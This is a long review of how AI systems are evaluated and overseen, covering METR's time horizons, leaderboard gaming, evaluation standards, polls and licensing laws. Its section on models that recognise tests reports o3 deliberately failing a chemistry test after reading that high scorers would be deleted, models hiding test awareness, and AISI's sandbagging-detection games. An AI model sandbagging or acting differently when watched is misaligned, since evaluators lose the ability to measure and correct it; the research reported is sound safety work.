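METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It does not measure how long the model can work alone. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

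METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task. Software scores the results, and people review any runs in which the model may have cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

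log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, α is higher for more capable models, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. In an invented example with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, that is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon is only about 26 minutes. An attacker who can keep trying may care about the 50% horizon, while a hospital may care about the 80% horizon because it needs reliable results.

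The chart of these horizons has influenced people with very different aims. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that it helped build support for slowing down AI development, including from Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. They presume it also convinced investors that AI would pay off. To get from METR's measurements to the case for a slowdown, a reader has to accept five claims:

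- The time a person needs is a good measure of how hard a task is for a model.
- METR has enough suitable tasks to measure each model accurately.
- A model that completes METR's tasks could do similar work in a real job.
- Horizons will keep growing at about the same rate.
- Longer horizons make AI dangerous enough to justify slowing it down.

### What critics of the time horizon dispute

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the first claim by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. The time humans needed for a task predicted its difficulty well overall, but hardly at all for tasks between two and 30 minutes long. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's own curve, which allowed for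 this flat stretch, was better at predicting results they had held back.

They did not dispute that time horizons had grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the results almost matched METR's chart. The chart may therefore track progress well even where its estimates in minutes and hours are misleading.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that a model's repeated attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. The earlier examples of a model that fails 50 times assumed independence, so 50 failures at one task would rule out less than those calculations suggest.

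The human times are uncertain too. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempted each task, and METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that such errors changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not check this and asked METR for the data.

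METR's time horizon estimates became less precise as models improved, because it had too few tasks that the models failed. Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With so few failures, the upper end depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

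The claim about real jobs is weaker. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people it times are new to the project, like freelancers. In a 2025 follow-up, METR had an AI agent attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the automated tests for 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use without changes.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap is good evidence against reading the chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an office, but weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because METR had already said that its tasks were cleaner than real work.

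METR defends its exponential trend by arguing that an exponential curve fit the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. That fit cannot show how long the trend will last. Whether longer horizons justify a slowdown is partly what Weinberg called a trans-scientific question, one that science alone cannot answer, because it depends on who uses the models, how good the safeguards are and how much risk people will accept.

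### How METR answered, and where the measure stands

METR has accepted many of these criticisms and found some of the problems itself. Its researchers reported that the time people took was a poor guide to difficulty in tasks about understanding video. METR also makes its tests easier to criticise than most developers make theirs, because it publishes its code and much of its data, which Nguyen, Fithian and ErnestScribbler needed for their work.

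In the title of an update published on 20 November 2026, METR described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

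Models did worse when the work required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to real research but harder to grade impartially. METR's staff were judging AI attempts at their own job, so it would be worth having outsiders grade human and AI designs without knowing which were which.

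### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

METR chooses its own tasks and how to analyze the results. On some public leaderboards, developers can also influence the result. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which developers often quote when they release a model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied about two million Arena contests and found that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model and release only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30%. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

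Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the model versions tested are identical. If each rating varies by chance with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest of 27 ratings will be about 20 points above the true value on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and received ratings 17 points apart.

The site's operator, LMArena, replied that it had announced its policy on private testing in 2024 and that any developer could test models privately. It said it publishes ratings only for models that developers release, and that new votes after release soon remove the effect of a lucky score. It also objected that the experiment on training data used a different benchmark and that the study undercounted open models.

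New votes correct for luck, but a developer that tries 27 versions can also learn which style of answer voters like, and that advantage remains. If people read the rating as a measure of what voters like, the developer has simply made a more popular model, but private testing makes the rating misleading as a measure of general ability. In April 2025, Meta advertised that an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, ranked second. The version it released came 32nd. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy as expected, and changed its rules.

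Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several people who wrote the study worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was becoming a company that would need developers' business.

### Developers' scores and outsiders' reruns

The obvious way to detect selective reporting is to compare developers' scores with those of outsiders who run the same tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that this comparison is rarely possible, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

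Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This count includes disagreements between outsiders, and some of the gaps may be due to chance or different settings, so it does not show that developers inflate their results. Reports of 96.5% of results left out at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test. Among pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none.

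The FrontierMath results cannot settle the question either, because Epoch did not test the same model on the same questions as OpenAI. A fair study would take a random sample of developers' published scores and rerun each test with the original settings, which would be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues note that running one broad set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone, even though two companies waived their charges.

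### Models that recognise tests

A rerun also gives a false result if the model behaves differently whenever someone tests it. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes two ways this can happen. The model may hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may behave more cooperatively than it would in ordinary use.

In one experiment, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test and let it find a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. This shows that a model can sandbag when it has an obvious reason to, but not how often models do so in normal evaluations.

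AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. O'Brien does not report how often the model mistook ordinary use for a test. We would need that figure too, because a model that called every conversation a test would score 100%. The drop in mentions is still worrying, because evaluators often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect that it has recognized a test.

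Sandbagging would make METR's time horizons too short, while tidy tasks make them too long as a guide to real work. Nobody knows the size of either error well enough to correct for both.

### Evaluations described as standards

When officials rely on a test, somebody has decided it is good enough. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and officials obscure this decision by speaking of evaluations as if they were standards. They use "standard" to mean an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. They think the comparison gives evaluations an authority that standards earn through consensus.

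OpenAI supports its claim to be "leading the way in safety" partly with its own evaluations. In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which produces AI benchmarks, has called benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

Unlike a company that publishes a benchmark, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has national standards bodies as members and rules on balanced representation and handling objections. A final draft passes only if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In other industries, a test usually checks whether a product meets a standard that people have already agreed on. In AI, as Abdu and Jacobs point out, the test often comes first and takes the place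 of the standard.

Their argument also applies to non-profit evaluators. STREAM and AEF-1 both came from groups of practitioners, and neither went through a procedure like ISO's. Calling them standards may lead officials to assume that people with other interests have had a formal chance to object.

Abdu and Jacobs interpret public statements and do not measure whether the word "standard" has changed any official's mind. They interpret Dario Amodei as arguing for delaying regulation when he told a US Senate subcommittee that testing was much less developed for AI than for aeroplanes and cars, and asked for funding for measurement research. This interpretation is doubtful because the passage they quote does not ask for a delay.

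Defenders of today's evaluators can reply that formal standards take too long. ISO says it usually needs about three years to produce one, and by then developers will have replaced their models many times. In 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support the EU AI Act, and the standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline.

Industry also has a lot of influence over formal standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that 55% of the members of the main European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Abdu and Jacobs concede that powerful companies may push for complicated standards that keep competitors out, and that small groups of firms have bypassed the slower standards bodies since the 1980s. They do not think making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem.

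A formal procedure would still help with rules that need to last, such as what an evaluator must report and who may object to a method. The tests themselves change too fast for a three-year process, so officials could let evaluators keep revising them, as long as nobody presents a new test as an agreed standard.

### Plans fixed in advance and joint tests

Evaluators could prevent some disputes by publishing their plans before they test a model, as drug researchers do when they register a trial. METR could say in advance which curve it will fit and above what length it won't give a number. This practice seems very rare in AI. Reuel and colleagues' records of 635 benchmarks include a field for advance plans, which was empty for every benchmark. The field is new, so some plans may exist elsewhere.

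In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government institutes led a joint pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1. The pilot covered the model's general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages, and showed that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise covered ten languages, and another in 2025 tested AI agents. The institutes said they ran the agent exercise to improve their methods, not to rate the models.

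Such exercises can show whether two competent teams get the same answer and, if they do not, which settings matter. Because both teams run the same test, the exercises cannot show whether its questions are relevant. Each institute could instead design its own test of the same risk. If the tests ranked models differently, at least one would be a poor measure of that risk.

In the summer of 2025, rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused far less often but made more errors. The companies could agree on these results and still disagree about which models were safer, because Claude does better if the score counts only errors, while OpenAI's models do better if it counts only correct answers.

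### Dissent and "insufficient evidence"

An evaluation report should show this kind of disagreement. An evaluator could print a critic's alternative analysis beside its own, with the range of results that both consider reasonable. For the time horizon, METR could have reported that it and its critics agreed on exponential growth but disagreed about what a tenfold increase meant. Readers currently have to piece this together from several papers and blog posts.

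Sometimes the right conclusion is that the evidence is insufficient. METR set a good example when it warned about measurements above 16 hours, giving up precise-looking numbers that would have attracted attention. If "insufficient evidence" were an ordinary finding, evaluators under pressure from developers or donors would have an honest alternative.

Someone still has to decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards under its policy, but it applied them because it could not rule this out. Default assumptions in chemical regulation work similarly. Without such a rule, a developer could treat "insufficient evidence" as permission to release a model, and would gain from making its models hard to test.

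### When hidden questions make a score worse

Keeping test questions secret seems like a way to stop developers from training their models on them. Dave and colleagues examined this idea in a simulation of six developers, whose customers, funders and regulator reacted to benchmark scores over 40 rounds. They compared making every benchmark public with keeping every benchmark hidden, and measured the gap between each score and user satisfaction.

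Hiding the questions narrowed the gap on ten of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. This happened in all ten runs in which language models played the developers, funders and regulator.

The gap widened because the hidden questions weighted skills slightly differently. Suppose a model scores 50 out of 100 for medical knowledge and 80 for general reasoning. It would score 60.5 on a public medical benchmark that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, but 65 on a hidden version that weights them equally. If its users' satisfaction is 55, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 5.5 points to 10, even though the model has not changed.

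Dave and colleagues built this difference in skills into the simulation rather than finding it in real hidden tests. When the hidden questions measured the same skills as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. With a different set of starting benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the simpler version of the simulation. They describe their results as hypotheses and have not tested them on real leaderboards.

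Before an evaluator replaces public questions with hidden ones, it should check that both sets measure the same skills, for example by giving both to models that could not have seen either. Otherwise, people might mistake a fall in scores for proof of cheating or a rise for progress.

### Checking the method separately

Developers and evaluators both have reasons to defend tests they already use. In toxicology, a European Commission laboratory checks new alternatives to animal tests. In a typical study, several laboratories receive chemicals under code numbers, so they cannot tell which are toxic. The organisers then check whether the laboratories' results agree and whether the test gives the right answer for chemicals whose effects are known.

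AISI has tried a version of this on methods for detecting sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), one team trained some of a set of five models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. A model that convincingly imitated a weaker one could defeat tests that relied only on its answers. Giving the models a small amount of extra training on the task was the only approach that consistently brought out their full ability.

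This is much stronger evidence about a method than its inventor's opinion, because the organisers knew the right answers. However, the models were set up to sandbag, and one that learned to do so by itself might be harder or easier to catch. AISI also runs its own evaluations, so it has a stake in which methods the field uses. A separate body could do this work for all evaluators if it neither sold tests nor assessed models for release.

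Such a body could not plant known answers about biological attacks or other catastrophes. For more common harms, Weidinger and colleagues suggest comparing test results from before release with what happens when people use the system. If a model passes a coding test but users often misunderstand the code it writes, the test needs to cover clarity too. This comparison requires records of real use, most of which are held by developers.

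## Public trust in evaluators and the laws that license them

An evaluator with a sound test still needs people to accept its right to judge. Polls find that most Americans want independent checks on AI, but this is weak evidence that they trust any particular evaluator. In 2026 several US states passed laws on who may carry out these checks, though the laws mostly leave developers free to pick their own evaluators.

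### Whom people say they trust

Fathom is a US non-profit that promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Its *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) polled 2,036 people on how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails".

| | Trust a lot or some | Trust a lot |
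|---|---|---|
| Independent experts, including those from public interest groups | 56% | 22% |
| Independent organisations | 54% | 18% |
| Non-profits | 51% | 16% |
| Companies developing AI | 50% | 20% |
| State agencies | 44% | 14% |
| Federal agencies | 42% | 14% |

Fathom concludes that Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry". That is a fair description of the experts' lead over government, but they led AI companies by only six percentage points overall and by one point among Republicans.

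The survey's description of independent experts was also easy to like. It mentioned "groups representing the public interest" but did not say who the experts were, so one respondent could picture a university engineer, another a consumer campaigner, and both could give the same answer. Neither had to consider METR's donors, free tokens or former OpenAI staff. The survey therefore cannot show whether people trust METR, AISI or any other actual body, and most respondents had probably never heard of them.

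The trust question also included no findings, so the answers are weak evidence of legitimacy. Researchers could describe a real evaluator to all respondents, tell half that it had judged a popular model safe and the other half that it had judged the model dangerous, and then ask whether the evaluator should have the right to judge. With a sample of Fathom's size, they could expect to detect a difference of about six points between the halves. They could test the effect of an evaluator's funding in the same way.

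Other polls found more support for independent checks than Fathom found for any group that might do the checking. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pollsters told respondents in the question that AI might develop more slowly as a result. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. When asked about regulations that the industry drafts, 43% said they were mainly designed to benefit the companies and 9% said mainly to protect the public. Asking the same question about rules that evaluators draft would be useful.

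Support can weaken when a question mentions a trade-off. Fathom commissioned another online survey of 2,036 people in early 2026. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), 90% said it was important to verify that AI products for children were safe before anyone used them. But Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that people were split when the alternative was faster release with continued monitoring.

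People can also want oversight without having an overseer in mind. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 US adults, of whom 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI at six or more out of ten. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "None of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, though some respondents may have distrusted every option. The question was about running AI rather than testing it, and the options did not include independent experts.

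Fathom has also polled people on its own proposal. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, 67% of respondents had a positive impression of the idea and 17% a negative one. Few of them would have known about IVOs beforehand, so their answers probably depended heavily on how Fathom described the idea. Fathom takes no corporate donations, but its chief executive has publicly argued for a federal bill based on the proposal.

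### What people in the field say

Virginia's General Assembly passed a law in April 2026 ordering a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and asked for recommendations by 1 November. Alaina Smith, Jasmine McKenzie and Maurice Jones of Virginia State University surveyed practitioners for the study. Kalkar and colleagues report that respondents thought IVOs would be most useful where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was too weak. Respondents rated technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification. They also thought IVOs combined with other kinds of oversight would catch real harms at least as well as IVOs alone.

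Kalkar and three colleagues do not say how many people answered the survey. Two of the four organise a project at the university centre that produced it, so they are not entirely independent of the survey.

Drawing on interviews, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often know the same people and think about AI risks in similar ways. Interviews can uncover such ties better than a public poll can, but they cannot show how common the ties are or whether they have changed a result. If both the survey and the interviews are right, the people who best meet the practitioners' main condition, technical expertise, are often those with the closest ties to developers.

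### State laws and federal bills

The table, drawn from Kalkar and colleagues' comparison, shows how much the new laws differ.

| | Who approves evaluators | Must developers have an evaluation? | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | Government Operations Agency | No | Safety, mainly of models |
| California AB 1405 (enacted September 2026) | Auditors register with the same agency by 2029 | No | Not specified |
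| Connecticut HB 5222 (enacted May 2026) | Department of Consumer Protection, for a pilot with up to five IVOs | No | Set by the state |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | No body specified | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Catastrophic |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill, July 2026) | Department of Commerce | Very large developers, every six months | Catastrophic |

None of the provisions that Kalkar and colleagues describe stops developers from choosing their evaluators or requires someone else to pay. Illinois will require developers to commission their own audits. In California and Connecticut, companies can decide whether to seek an evaluation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the intended result as a "competitive marketplace" of licensed organisations. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but developers could still choose the most lenient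 of the competent ones, much as bond issuers could with rating agencies.

The laws barely define independence. California requires IVOs to demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Illinois requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of developers, which doesn't settle hard cases such as METR's free tokens. A commercial auditor has to charge somebody, and if the developer pays, "financially independent" can only mean something like having no shares in the developer and no other business with it. The phrase does not obviously cover friendships with the developer's staff or the hope of a job there.

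The laws and bills also differ on who writes the test standard. Connecticut will set the standards for its pilot. California will judge IVOs partly on their own documented methods, which gives today's evaluators a lot of influence over what counts as a good test. Many of the bills refer to existing federal, state or international guidance because there is no agreed standard for AI.

The FRONTIER AI Act would have CAISI, the US government's testing institute, develop standards for evaluation. Another federal proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license evaluators. If Congress adopted both ideas, one agency would write the standards, license other evaluators and conduct evaluations itself.

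Some of these measures reward companies that pass. In Connecticut, a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. Fathom also suggests a "rebuttable presumption of compliance", under which a court would assume the company had met its obligations unless the other side proved otherwise. The discussion draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. An evaluator would then have less to lose if caught shading a report, and so would be more tempted to do it. Lawsuits can also reveal misconduct to the public, as they did with Monsanto's ghostwriting.

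### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act, unlike these US provisions, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can do this if the developer's information is insufficient or if it suspects a systemic risk. The developer must provide access and can be fined for refusing. The Commission can therefore appoint an evaluator that the developer would not have chosen.

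The Commission has also appointed the members of its scientific panel, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Members must be independent of AI developers, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, which the UN panel does not do for its own members. The panel can warn the Commission about a dangerous model, but the Commission decides how to respond. Panel members also help develop evaluation methods, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out evaluations, so like METR they may apply methods they helped to write.

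Most routine testing falls under a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Developers choose the evaluators themselves, so in ordinary cases the EU's approach is close to the American one. The code also exempts developers that search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. This exemption is realistic, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

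### A pooled fund for evaluations

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system in which companies pay for evaluations but do not choose the evaluator. It would work like this:

1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI are risky enough to need an outside evaluation. A standards body sets minimum requirements for evaluations, and research institutions test whether the methods work.
2. An oversight body licenses evaluators for particular kinds of work, checks samples of what they do, and can withdraw a licence. It does not evaluate AI systems itself.
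3. Companies pay compulsory fees into a fund, on a sliding scale.
4. A fund administrator chooses the evaluator for each job, with a committee overseeing its choices. It pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings.
5. An arbitration authority settles disputes about access. If a company disputes a finding, one or more other licensed evaluators review it.

A company could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but not just because it expected a more favorable report from another evaluator. Evaluators could not sell advice to companies they evaluate. They would not earn more for finding more failures, so they would have one less reason to exaggerate danger. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto, and another part would help new evaluators enter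 the field.

The earlier hypothetical example of an unpaid AI evaluator shows why this might work. If the fund provided access and computing power regardless of the findings, only the job prospects of the evaluator's staff, worth $500,000, would still depend on pleasing the developer. The expected gain from slanting a report would fall from $200,000 to $50,000, well below the expected loss of $160,000. The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat also supports central assignment and payment, though it tested these measures together with back-checks.

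### One evaluation under the proposal

Kalkar and colleagues give the example of an AI tutor built on a large developer's model. The details that follow are invented. A company sells the tutor to schools, and the law requires an evaluation because children use it. The company and the developer both pay into the fund.

Three evaluators licensed to evaluate educational AI submit plans for testing a tutor. The committee rejects one plan because it does not explain how to test the tutor with children who read poorly. Another evaluator employs someone who used to work for the developer and agrees to keep that person off the project. The administrator compares the two remaining plans on quality and then on cost. Under the winning plan, the tutor fails if it misses more than 2% of messages in which a pupil hints at self-harm.

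The evaluator asks the developer for records of similar failures by the underlying model. The developer offers a summary instead, and the arbitration authority decides that the evaluator may read the records at the developer's office but not copy them. If the records had not existed, the evaluator could have reported insufficient evidence on this point, so the gap would not have counted as a pass.

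The tutor misses 20 of 400 test messages, or 5%. The company complains that some were too vague for anyone to understand. A second evaluator, paid from the fund's reserve, shows all 400 to teachers, who also miss four of the 20 that the tutor missed. Without those four, the tutor's failure rate is still about 4%. The company improves the tutor, and the first evaluator tests it again.

The company and the oversight body receive the full report. The developer learns how its model performed but not the company's trade secrets. Schools and parents get a public statement of the result, the version tested and the limits of the test, and the schools decide whether to buy the tutor. If the developer later replaces the model, the evaluator has to reassess the tutor.

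### Company auditors and "skilled persons"

Kalkar and colleagues borrow from several older arrangements, including the joint funding of the Health Effects Institute. Two of their models come from financial regulation. One is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects the work of company auditors. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The other is from Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require an outside expert, called a skilled person, to review a financial firm.

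| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays it | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company audit | The company | The company | PCAOB |
| UK skilled person review | The FCA or the firm | The firm | FCA |
| Proposed AI fund | Fund administrator | Companies, through the fund | Oversight body |

Public companies and stockbrokers pay compulsory fees to the PCAOB, and the SEC oversees its budget. But the fees pay for inspections of auditors, and each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB is a good precedent for a compulsory fee and an overseer, but not for a fund that assigns evaluators.

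Brundage and colleagues stay closer to the American model. They propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They also want people to wait before moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which such a body might supervise.

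Staff also move between oversight bodies and the firms they oversee. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, including that it altered past audit work after receiving stolen information about upcoming inspections by the PCAOB, which oversees auditors. The information came from people who worked at the PCAOB or had left it for KPMG. An AI oversight body would also need to keep its list of planned checks secret.

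A skilled person review is cheaper because the regulator orders one only when it has a reason to. AI regulators could adopt this approach without first building a whole system of new institutions. Lawmakers would have to define what justifies a review. The regulator would also have to notice a problem first, which is a serious limitation if the developer holds most of the evidence.

### Cost, delay and a shortage of evaluators

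Companies could pass some of the fees for a compulsory fund on to customers. Kalkar and colleagues argue that companies should still pay to have the risks they create checked, because they profit from those risks and know more about them than anyone else. A sliding scale of fees would reduce the burden on small developers. Drug companies already pay regulators user fees to review new drugs, though the deadlines introduced with those fees may have made some decisions worse.

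A voluntary fund would not need a new law, but it would be less secure. For example, Meta initially put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The money belongs to the trust, but the board relies on Meta for more funding.

Delay is harder to avoid, because choosing an evaluator, settling disputes and retesting could easily take longer than the two months or so between new models. Brundage and colleagues suggest occasional thorough reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety procedures, along with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. This would save time, but only for risks that automated tests can measure well.

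The shortage of evaluators may be the most serious practical problem. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that a legal requirement would create a market for it. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, whose article *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls the field "still young". Steady demand would probably attract more people over several years, but the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

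If only one team is qualified for a job, the fund administrator has no real choice. The new institutions would also need expert staff, and would probably recruit them from the same small group as the evaluators and developers. The institutions could then be legally independent of evaluators and developers while their staff were friends and former colleagues. Kalkar and colleagues propose phasing in the requirements, paying for training and letting small evaluators work together. Hiring experienced auditors and statisticians from outside AI would help too.

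### Capture and political control of the licensing body

A licensing body could favour established evaluators, for example by requiring procedures too expensive for newcomers, as Stigler would have expected. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude companies and evaluators from running the fund, publish the rules for assigning work and have the accounts audited every year. But they would house the fund administrator inside the oversight body. Although the two would be governed separately, anyone who gained influence over the whole organisation could affect both who gets a licence and who gets work.

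Government is another possible source of pressure. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government disclosed when it influenced the release of advanced models. Kalkar and colleagues say the oversight body doesn't have to be part of government, and point to ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering degrees.

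Making an oversight body private gives it limited protection from political pressure if politicians control its appointments. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its board. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, and his successor resigned in 2025 after the SEC's new chairman asked her to. Both changes came within months of a new president taking office. Fixed terms would help an AI oversight body only if its members could keep their jobs after publishing an unwelcome decision.

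### Whose harms evaluators test for

Kalkar and colleagues think the new laws focus too much on catastrophes and the largest developers. By their account, a draft bill from Anthropic would let the government act only on an imminent risk from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The event would have to be able to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An AI tutor that ignores hints of self-harm would not qualify, nor would a program that unfairly rejects job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues also argue that schools and employers need to know how a system works in their own setting, which testing the underlying model cannot show.

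People who prioritise catastrophic risks can reply that society can learn from everyday failures and correct them, but might be unable to do so after a large enough catastrophe. A few developers also hold most of the information needed to assess such risks. Courts and regulators already deal with unfair hiring and unsafe products, although they may lack the expertise to examine an AI system. Both sides have a professional stake in how wide the remit is, since a narrow one suits groups that specialise in catastrophic risk as much as a wide one suits Kalkar and colleagues.

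Polls do not clearly show which AI risks the public most wants addressed. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people were "much more worried" about others using AI to do harm. In Fathom's 2025 survey, 78% supported guardrails to keep children safe, and the same share supported them against AI cyberattacks.

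A licensing system could cover both kinds of harm. Connecticut's pilot covers AI systems in use, and Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine. Dividing a limited number of evaluators between the two kinds is harder. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers, not evaluators, decide which risks need testing. Lawmakers could also reserve part of a pooled fund for each kind of harm, so that a frightening incident of one kind would not use up the money for testing the other.
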